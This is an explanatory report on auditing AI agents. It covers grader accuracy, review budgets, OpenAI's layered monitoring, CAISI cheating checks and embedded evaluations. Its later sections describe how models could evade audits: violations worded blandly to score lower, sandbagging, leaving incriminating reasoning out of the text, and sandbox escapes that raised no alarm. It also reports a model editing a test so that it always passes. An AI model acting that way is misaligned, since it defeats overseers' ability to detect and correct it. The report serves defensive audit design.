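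Human reviewers and AI judges sometimes disagree because they apply different rules. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether coding agents did more than users had asked. A human reviewer checked 30 verdicts from three AI judges, assessing each case before seeing the verdict. Two of the judges matched the reviewer in every case the reviewer could decide. The third, which looked for agents that edited files when the user had only asked questions, matched in seven of ten.

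In all three disputed cases, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the person didn't count. The rubric covered any "editing, creating, or deleting files while answering", so Lim and Neo concluded that the person had misread it and kept the AI judge's verdicts. The wording supports them, but they decided after seeing the disagreements, and the choice matters because the judge's estimated precision was only 55% by the person's labels. It would be fairer to have someone else apply the written rule without knowing which verdict came from the AI. If reviewers keep making the same exception, the auditor should also consider whether the rule is too broad.

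### What the remedies cost

Making reviews more reliable usually takes time away from reading new traces. The table compares ways to use the company's 500 weekly reviews, assuming that reviewers make mistakes independently and that the remedies don't change how well each person reads.

| Use of the 500 reviews | Confirmed violations if reviewers recognise 80% | If they recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|
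| Read 500 traces once | 52 | 39 |
| Read 250 traces twice | 52 | 46 |
| Read 450 once, plus 50 seeded violations | 51 | 38 |
| Read most once, and reread dismissed traces that scored above 3.8 | 55 | 44 |

Reviewing every trace twice is worthwhile only if individual reviewers miss more than about 19% of violations. Rereading only the high-scoring dismissals takes far fewer reviews. If reviewers recognize 80% of violations, they would dismiss about 11 traces a week that scored above 3.8, and about four of those would contain violations. Second readings would catch about three of the four, while using the same 11 reviews at the bottom of the queue would find a violation only about once a month.

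These gains will be smaller if some violations are hard for everyone, as the range from 8% to 75% in Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks suggests. For visual search, Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't.

**Seeded violations** are known cases that the auditor slips into the queue. Airports use a similar system, which projects images of guns or explosives onto X-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. For the company, adding 50 seeds a week would mean confirming about one fewer real violation a week. The seeds would make up for that loss if they raised the share of violations that reviewers recognize from 80% to 82%.

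Inserting known violations into the review queue may well help reviewers catch more real ones, at least of familiar kinds. In an experiment with 102 students, Becker and colleagues added 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary trials in which targets were rare. Students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, with no significant rise in false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier, only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than double screening.

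The auditor should vary the seeds, because Becker and colleagues found that the benefit was mainly for targets that resembled the seeded ones. The auditor should also spread the seeds through the week, because alertness may fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so this is weak evidence.

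Seeds also measure what share of violations reviewers recognise, which the auditor otherwise has to guess. If reviewers spot 40 of 50 seeds in a week, their true recognition rate is probably between 67% and 89%. After four weeks at the same rate, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. The estimate applies only to violations like the seeds, so seeds that are too obvious will make the reviewers look better than they are. The auditor also has to remove the seeds before counting real violations.

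**Blind review** requires no extra reviews, but it may slow people down. If working without the grader's notes added a minute to each case, the company could fit in about 470 reviews a week and would lose less than one confirmed violation. That small loss is worth accepting because the company can use blind verdicts to test the grader.

Short shifts have the weakest support. The findings on mind wandering make them plausible, but Dewis and colleagues studied how common the targets were, not how long people worked. A five-minute break every hour would mean about 42 fewer reviews and one fewer confirmed violation a week. The company could test different shift lengths by comparing how many seeded violations reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

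## What have audits in use found and reported?

Audits in use rely on people much less than the running example, in which people read every trace the audit selects. In the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, models do nearly all the reading, and people handle the urgent cases that remain.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

In March 2026 this system still resembled the single-grader pipeline in the running example. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviewed coding agents' sessions after they ended. It looked at both their reasoning and their use of tools, and sent suspicious cases to people. By October, OpenAI had put several automated layers in between:

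1. Probes on the model's internal activity screen the traffic cheaply. They pass on whatever looks suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest.
2. Another model reads the reasoning in the cases that the probes pass on.
3. An investigative agent, followed by an automated investigation, looks further into cases that still seem suspicious.
4. People handle the urgent cases.

If the company in the running example copied this design, its random 5% sample would contain about 5,000 traces a week, ten times as many as its reviewers can read. Having a model read the sample would reveal some of what the probes miss, but people would still need to read some of the traces the model cleared to find what it misses.

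OpenAI tested its monitoring on recorded incidents. The catch rates at three severity levels were 79.6%, 90.3% and 91.4%. With each of three models as the grader, the rates were 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6%.

These percentages all match whole numbers of incidents out of 93 (19, 59, 74, 84 and 85), so the tests probably used one set of 93 incidents. If so, the severity levels would describe how serious an alarm the monitor raised, not three separate groups of incidents. The monitor would have caught 74 incidents at the strictest level and 85 at the loosest. With only 93 incidents, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 70% to 87% at the strictest level and from 84% to 96% at the loosest.

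These catch rates mean little without matching false-positive rates, because any grader can catch more by flagging more. On the running example's curves, the same grader would catch 79.6% of violations with about 1,570 flags a week, and 91.4% with about 5,200. It would catch 20.4% at a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to six a week. The gap between OpenAI's best and worst graders could therefore come partly from how readily each one flags. Even so, a gap this wide is good evidence that an outsider needs to know which model a company uses as its grader.

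The test also covers only known incidents, so it can't show how well the monitors would catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the monitors, and it audits its current internal traffic. Simulated attacks can cover misbehaviour that hasn't happened yet, but they can't show how often misbehaviour occurs in real use. An audit of current traffic can show this, but only if someone reads cases that no layer flagged.

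One layer can have a higher catch rate than the whole system. If the probes sent 90% of incidents to the reading model and it caught 79.6% of those, the two layers together would catch about 72%. The random 5% would add less than half a percentage point.

OpenAI has also started to publish individual cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports can help other auditors write rubrics and build test sets. They are little help in estimating how often violations occur, since six cases could come from ten violations or ten thousand. In December 2026, *How we measure alignment* described monitoring alongside fixed tests for known risks and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model's alignment, and discussed the limits of each method.

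### Looking for cheating in government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, had too many test transcripts to search by hand for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it used three AI reviewers instead. Each reviewer received:

- a rubric listing the known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new;
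- the transcript, including the model's messages, its use of tools and the results;
- the model's score and information about the intended solution, such as the correct code change for a programming task.

Each reviewer gave a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers for each kind of cheating it found. It could also mark cases where cheating had led directly to a successful solution. The system then combined the three reviewers' scores, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

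Averaging prevents one overconfident reviewer from raising a false alarm, but it can also discard cases of cheating that only one reviewer can recognise. Scores of 10, 1 and 1 average 4, which is below the cut-off, while scores of 7, 7 and 1 average 5, which reaches it.

The message numbers give a person somewhere to start checking. The description covers the AI reviewers but not how people checked their flags, and precision can't be determined from the cut-off alone. To learn how often the AI reviewers were wrong, an auditor would need people to judge a sample of transcripts from both sides of the cut-off.

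### Checking the graders against people

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, did make that comparison. They were looking for faults in tests of AI agents, not for misbehaviour by the agents, but they faced the same problem of finding rare faults in long transcripts. They searched for four kinds:

- **Guessable answers:** a model could pass by guessing.
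- **Exposed answers:** a model could find the answer without doing the task.
- **Unclear format:** the instructions didn't specify the form of the answer, so a correct solution could fail.
- **Broken tools:** a model could fail because of faulty software or missing resources.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored transcripts from 0 to 3 for each fault, and a score of 2 or more counted as a flag. For each test, Mohl and colleagues aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts. They then reweighted the results to represent all the transcripts.

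People made 742 checks in all. The table gives the weighted results. The precision figures are approximate, calculated from the catch rates and F1 scores.

| Fault | Grader | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable answers | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 14% | 61% | 0.74 |
| Guessable answers | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 6% | 70% | 0.54 |
| Exposed answers | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% | 0.50 |
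| Exposed answers | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% | 0.50 |
| Unclear format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 3% | 38% | 0.30 |
| Unclear format | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 11% | 31% | 0.37 |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 11% | 17% | 0.27 |
| Broken tools | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 8% | 12% | 0.14 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision, so it is low if either is low. Graders with the same F1 can still perform very differently. Both graders scored 0.50 on exposed answers, but GPT-5.4 caught 70% of them with many false alarms, while Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% with far fewer.

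F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. GPT-5.4 was about seven times as likely to flag a faulty transcript as a sound one, both for guessable answers and for broken tools. Its F1 was 0.74 for guessable answers and 0.27 for broken tools, mainly because guessable answers were more common. The published rates imply that guessable answers affected roughly 19% of transcripts and broken tools about 3%. If only one transcript in 1,000 had a guessable answer, the same grader's F1 would fall from 0.74 to about 0.01. Sonnet 4.6's F1 of 0.14, by contrast, was low because that grader could barely tell broken tools from working ones.

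Many false alarms arose because the graders didn't know what a test was for. In CORE-Bench, for example, models have to reproduce published research, and installing missing software is part of the task. The graders reported the missing software as a fault. Giving graders information about the intended solution, as CAISI's prompts do, might prevent some of these mistakes.

Mohl and colleagues also tried combining the two graders. Averaging the scores and rounding down lowered the catch rate for broken tools to 10%. Accepting a flag from either grader raised it to 78%, with a false-positive rate of 17%. Averaging works badly when one grader is weak, so an auditor should check each grader separately before combining them.

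The human labels also have weaknesses. The reviewers could see the graders' verdicts, which may have influenced them, and Mohl and colleagues warn that people may have missed faults in long or technical transcripts. If people and graders missed the same faults, the true catch rates are lower than those in the table. But the graders found faults that people would have struggled to find unaided. In one CORE-Bench task, an agent was supposed to run three scripts and read two labels from the resulting chart. It read the labels from the chart's code instead. A grader flagged this, and the person who checked the flag gave the fault the highest severity score.

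### How much human checking the study needed

Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed faults to measure a catch rate, but struggled to collect them even though they deliberately sampled flagged transcripts. With random sampling, they would need to check about 1,000 transcripts to find that many if 10% were faulty.

They also calculated that people who recognise 80% of faults would have to read about 75 transcripts without finding a fault to rule out a fault rate of 5%. An AI grader that catches 50% of faults would have to read about 120.

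The figure for AI graders is hard to use. Even a grader that wrongly flags only 3% of sound transcripts, the lowest rate in the table, would raise at least one false alarm in 120 transcripts about 97% of the time. People would therefore have to check the flags before calling the sample clean. The assumed catch rate is also optimistic, since five of the eight catch rates in the table are below 50%. At a catch rate of 25%, the grader would need to read about 240 transcripts.

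### Having outsiders test separate claims

Even detailed figures require some trust in the company that publishes them. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wants outside evaluators to check such figures from inside the company. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results.

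monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply this approach to the monitoring of AI agents inside AI companies. They list six claims, which include:

- **Coverage:** monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally.
- **Capability:** the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which an AI agent operates inside the company without authorisation.
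- **Trust:** the company can trust the monitors themselves, which often run on its own internal models.

Each claim needs different evidence. An evaluator could test coverage by comparing a list of everything that runs the company's models with a list of what the monitors receive. The evaluator could test capability by staging an incident and checking whether anyone notices. Neither test would show whether a monitor might ignore misbehaviour by a model similar to itself.

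Reporting the claims separately also keeps a strong result on one from hiding a weak result on another. Suppose the running example's monitors covered only 90% of traffic, and violations were equally common in the rest. The grader would still flag 65% of the violations in monitored traffic, and reviewers would still recognise 80% of those, but the company would confirm only about 47 of its 100 weekly violations instead of 52. A random sample of monitored traces could not reveal this difference, because it would include no unmonitored traffic.

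monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out containment, such as sandboxes and automatic blocking. Their concern is whether the company would notice an agent getting around a monitor and disclose the incident properly. A company could therefore satisfy all their claims and still fail to prevent the harm.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's first attempt at this kind of work, a pilot in which six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether models try to subvert human control during internal use, and whether reasoning relevant to such attempts would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

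Six people working for four months have about 4,000 hours, enough to read roughly 16,000 random traces at 15 minutes each. If they found no violations, that would show that fewer than about one trace in 5,400 contained one, assuming they recognised every violation they read. This would be useful, but it would leave no time to test coverage or stage incidents. A better plan would be to check the company's own sampling and reread some of the traces its reviewers cleared.

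Outsiders may also depend on the company for computing power. Hall and Thompson report that during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions. AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so companies would also need to repeat the tests.

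### The figures an audit should publish

An outsider can calculate an audit's assurance only if the company publishes enough of the underlying counts. The following would be sufficient for an audit like the running example:

| Figures to publish | Why an outsider needs them |
|---|---|
| Total traces in the period, and how many the monitors received | To find how much traffic the audit leaves out |
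| Traces flagged at each layer, and how many people read | To find how many flags nobody checked |
| Violations confirmed among the flagged traces, by principle and severity | To calculate precision and compare catches with estimated misses |
| Size of the random sample of unflagged traces, how the company drew it, who read it and what they found | To calculate an upper limit on missed violations |
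| Seeded violations given to reviewers and the number they recognised | To correct the upper limit for reviewers' misses |
| Clean traces that reviewers wrongly confirmed in blind checks | To tell real violations in the random sample from reviewers' mistakes |
| Grader's catch rate, with the number and origin of the test cases, and its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic | To judge whether the test results apply to real use |
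| Dates of changes to the model, grader or principles, and when the company decided to stop sampling | To decide which weeks to combine and whether the confidence level is valid |

Percentages should come with the counts behind them. A catch rate of 80% could mean that the audit caught 4 of 5 violations or 800 of 1,000, and only the second is a precise measurement. If the company sampled some groups of traces more heavily than others, it should also publish the size of each group so that outsiders can reweight the results.

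Suppose the company in the running example reported after 30 weeks that human reviewers had read 3,000 random unflagged traces and found no violations, and that they had recognised 80% of seeded violations. An outsider could calculate, with 95% confidence, that the company had missed an average of at most about 125 violations a week in its unflagged traffic.

Without the seeding result, the outsider might assume that reviewers miss nothing and put the limit at 100. If an AI grader with a 50% catch rate had read the sample instead of people, the limit would be about 200. If the monitors had received only 90% of the traffic, none of these limits would apply to the 10,000 traces a week they didn't receive.

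Some details may be too sensitive to publish, such as the exact threshold or which internal systems have no monitor. Embedded evaluators could check these details in confidence, and the company could still publish the total number of unmonitored traces.

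## Does the assurance hold if the model can anticipate the audit?

The running example's catch rate is based on the assumption that the audit doesn't affect how the model breaks the rules. This is reasonable for accidents, because a model that misreads a scan and invents a match will probably do so about as often, and in much the same words, whether or not anyone checks. The auditor can therefore estimate from past traces how often this happens and how often the grader catches it. But if a model has learnt what auditors look for, its violations may change in response to the audit, and past catch rates are a poor guide.

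The table shows what would happen if the company's 100 weekly violations became blander and scored lower, while everything else stayed the same.

| Average score of violations | Among the top 500 | Confirmed, if reviewers recognise 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the running example) | 65 | 52 |
| 2 | 28 | 22 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0 (same as clean traces) | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

Reviewers who saw their confirmed cases fall from 52 a week to five could easily conclude that the model had improved.

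Thresholds calibrated on past cases have the same weakness, because the new violations do not resemble those in the calibration set. The false-positive rate is more reliable because it depends only on clean traces. The audit could therefore keep producing the expected number of false alarms while missing nearly every violation.

Test results can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

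AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming* describes AI control as a field that develops practical ways to prevent catastrophic outcomes from models that may not be safe. In trusted monitoring, one of the field's methods, a weaker but trusted model scores a stronger model's work, and people audit a limited number of the most suspicious cases. Researchers then measure how many harmful cases the audits catch.

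### What a random draw still guarantees

Bland wording can lower a trace's score, but it can't keep the trace out of a random sample. If people review 100 of the week's 100,000 traces at random, each trace has a 1 in 1,000 chance of review. For a model that commits *k* violations in the week:

chance that reviewers draw at least one ≈ 1 − 0.999ᵏ

With 100 violations, the chance that 100 reviews find at least one is about 9.5%, and with 1,000 it is about 63%. It reaches 95% at nearly 3,000 violations, which is also the upper limit that 100 clean reviews support.

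The chance that reviewers draw a violation grows as the model commits more of them. At 100 violations a week, reviewers have a 50% chance of having drawn at least one after seven weeks and a 95% chance after 30. On average, though, a model would commit about 1,000 violations before reviewers drew the first.

Random review can therefore limit how often a model misbehaves, but it offers almost no protection against a model that misbehaves only once. A single disastrous violation has a 99.9% chance of not being sampled. Even if the company used all 500 of its reviews on random traces, that chance would be 99.5%.

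The guarantee also requires a random sample that the model can't predict or influence, so the company should draw it after the traces are complete. Extending the result to next week is riskier when violations are deliberate than when they are accidental, because the model may adapt in the meantime.

Drawing a violation helps only if the reviewer recognises it. The table shows how much this matters with 100 random reviews a week.

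| Share of violations reviewers recognise | Chance of catching at least one of 100 | Chance of catching at least one of 1,000 | Upper limit after 3,000 reviews that find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 63% | 100 a week |
| 80% | 7.7% | 55% | 125 a week |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 1,000 a week |

If reviewers recognised none of the violations, all 3,000 apparently clean traces could contain one. Seeded violations can't fully settle which row applies, because a model that adapts may produce violations unlike the seeded ones.

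### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied such contests, called inspection games, since the 1960s, originally for arms control. An inspector with limited resources chooses what to check, and someone who might gain from breaking the rules chooses whether to break them. If ticket inspectors always board the eight o'clock train, fare dodgers can take the nine o'clock, so inspectors do better by choosing trains at random. Reading only the 500 highest-scoring traces is also predictable, and it leaves every trace below the cut-off unchecked.

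In the simplest version, a rule-breaker who escapes detection makes some gain, and one who is caught pays some penalty. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if:

penalty ÷ gain > (1 − chance of being caught) ÷ chance of being caught

A fine of 20 times the fare deters a calculating fare dodger if inspectors check more than one passenger in 21. By the same calculation, a 1 in 1,000 chance of review deters a violation only if the penalty exceeds 999 times the gain. If reviewers recognise only 80% of violations, the penalty has to exceed 1,249 times the gain.

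It isn't clear what would count as a penalty for an AI model. The company could retrain or withdraw it, but that prospect might not affect the model's behavior in the way the theory assumes. It would be safer to rely on random review for detection and treat any deterrence as a bonus.

High-scoring traces are still worth reading, because accidental violations score high and a strategic model may slip up. Splitting the budget between the 400 top-scoring traces and 100 random ones lets reviewers catch most of the violations that the grader can detect, and gives every trace some chance of review.

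### Why companies avoid penalising bad reasoning

The number of violations reviewers can recognise depends partly on whether models still reveal them in their reasoning. OpenAI showed in March 2025 that training can remove this evidence. It gave a model a lower reward whenever a monitor detected an intention to cheat in the model's reasoning. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. In one example, the model's reasoning looked like ordinary debugging before it edited a test so that the test would always pass.

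The monitor in that experiment could see only the reasoning. A reviewer who also saw the edited test would have had a good chance of catching the model. Still, if a company used its audit results to penalise suspicious reasoning, it could make the audit less effective even as the traces looked cleaner.

OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations, described monitoring that reasoning as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. It recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect such monitoring.

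### The case that reasoning still helps

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides the most extensive evidence in favour of reading the reasoning, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations changed a detail in the task and tested whether a monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions and tested whether the monitor could tell which steps the model had taken. A third group tested whether the monitor could predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

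In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could see the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, in which models learn from rewards, did not make the models noticeably harder to monitor.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these evaluations, also reports that a weak monitor watching a strong model did better with more computing time, and that the extra time helped more when the monitor could read the model's reasoning. This result is encouraging for trusted monitoring.

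OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". The models' reasoning about the question was more useful to monitors than the replies were, though OpenAI called the results preliminary. An auditor could ask such questions for the few hundred traces that people review.

Each evaluation covered one aspect of reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledged that the results might not carry over to real misbehaviour. Monitors did very poorly on a test of reasoning about sycophancy. The evaluations also predate the models that changed the situation in 2026.

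### The decline in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote. In tests of that control, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures come from OpenAI's system card, as quoted in the LessWrong commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*.

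Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in one evaluation, simply telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the decline to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that intelligence doesn't explain all of the decline, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. If Korbak is right, developers could follow OpenAI's 2025 advice and still lose much of the evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

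AISI found a similar trend across developers. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技 gives these results:

- **Reasoning without writing:** GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes.
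- **Control over the text:** recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Avoiding a monitor that sees only actions:** in the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

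All three results need qualifying. AISI had warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems used for an earlier estimate of its ability to do maths without writing out its reasoning. The result on leaving out content comes from models that had explicit instructions to do so, and AISI has no figures on how often models do this in real use. The sandbox test used a pre-release model with its safeguards off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and the 45% figure covers only the rest, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor in that test didn't read the model's reasoning, so the test can't show how much reading it would have helped.

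AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Missing reasons without any attempt to hide

Reasoning can also leave out what matters when nobody has told the model to hide anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven models tasks containing a detail that shouldn't have affected the answer. For example, a user choosing a flight might mention that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. The detail appeared in passing in one version of the tasks, while in the other the user told the model to act on it and conceal having done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning in cases where the model's behaviour had shifted.

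When the user had asked for concealment, the monitor detected the influence in 60% to 94% of cases, because the instruction tended to appear in the reasoning. When the detail appeared in passing, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in the third, and about the same in the fourth. In one kind of task, adding instructions that a developer might reasonably use to reduce bias cut detection from 16% to 5%, although the detail still influenced the answers.

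The monitor's job was unusually easy because it knew exactly which detail to look for, but it saw only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning. The study covers biased choices rather than sabotage, but it suggests that a grader tested on deliberate concealment could do much worse on ordinary bias. Whether a violation is accidental or strategic therefore doesn't determine whether it is visible.

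Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied when nine open models settled on an answer across seven reasoning benchmarks. After each written step, they used the model's internal activity to estimate how strongly it already favoured the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches their detectors found, the internal signal had already settled but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation.

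Much of that later text seems to have made no difference. When the team replaced steps that showed only this pattern, the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. The mismatch varied greatly by task, and agreement ranged from 4% to 92% across combinations of model and benchmark.

These results don't show that the models were hiding misbehaviour. The models were fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters), and the internal signal tracked only the correct answer. But reviewers should be careful about treating a written check as proof that the model checked before deciding. If the invoice model wrote "I have compared all the totals", the reviewer would still need to compare the totals with the bank statement.

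Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict the model's behaviour. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, a model might decide to cheat before writing anything and then mention the plan anyway, which would be enough for a grader to detect the cheating. The reverse can also happen, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) stresses that readable, faithful reasoning helps only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour. So the evidence from OpenAI and the evidence from Li and colleagues can both be right.

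### Violations that need written reasoning

Violations that require written reasoning may be the hardest for models to hide. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra secretly solve maths problems while it worked on another task. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions detected this every time, although it had been told to look for irrelevant maths. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning.

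*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a task can require the model to write out reasoning without writing anything incriminating. In the invoice case, matching 40 invoices takes written work, but deciding to report that they all match takes almost none. If the model left that decision out of its reasoning, a reviewer could still compare the nine unreadable scans in the trace with the final answer, but a reviewer who saw only the reasoning would have no reason to object.

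A fall in flags is therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, as OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggest. But in the running example, the audit would also catch half as many violations if their average score fell by just 0.85 points, even with no improvement in behaviour.

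A hidden drop in the catch rate is less likely for violations that leave evidence in code or logs, because monitors given only the model's actions reportedly worked better on Astra than on earlier models. Sandbagging is a bigger concern, since METR found that access to the reasoning was key to detecting it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."
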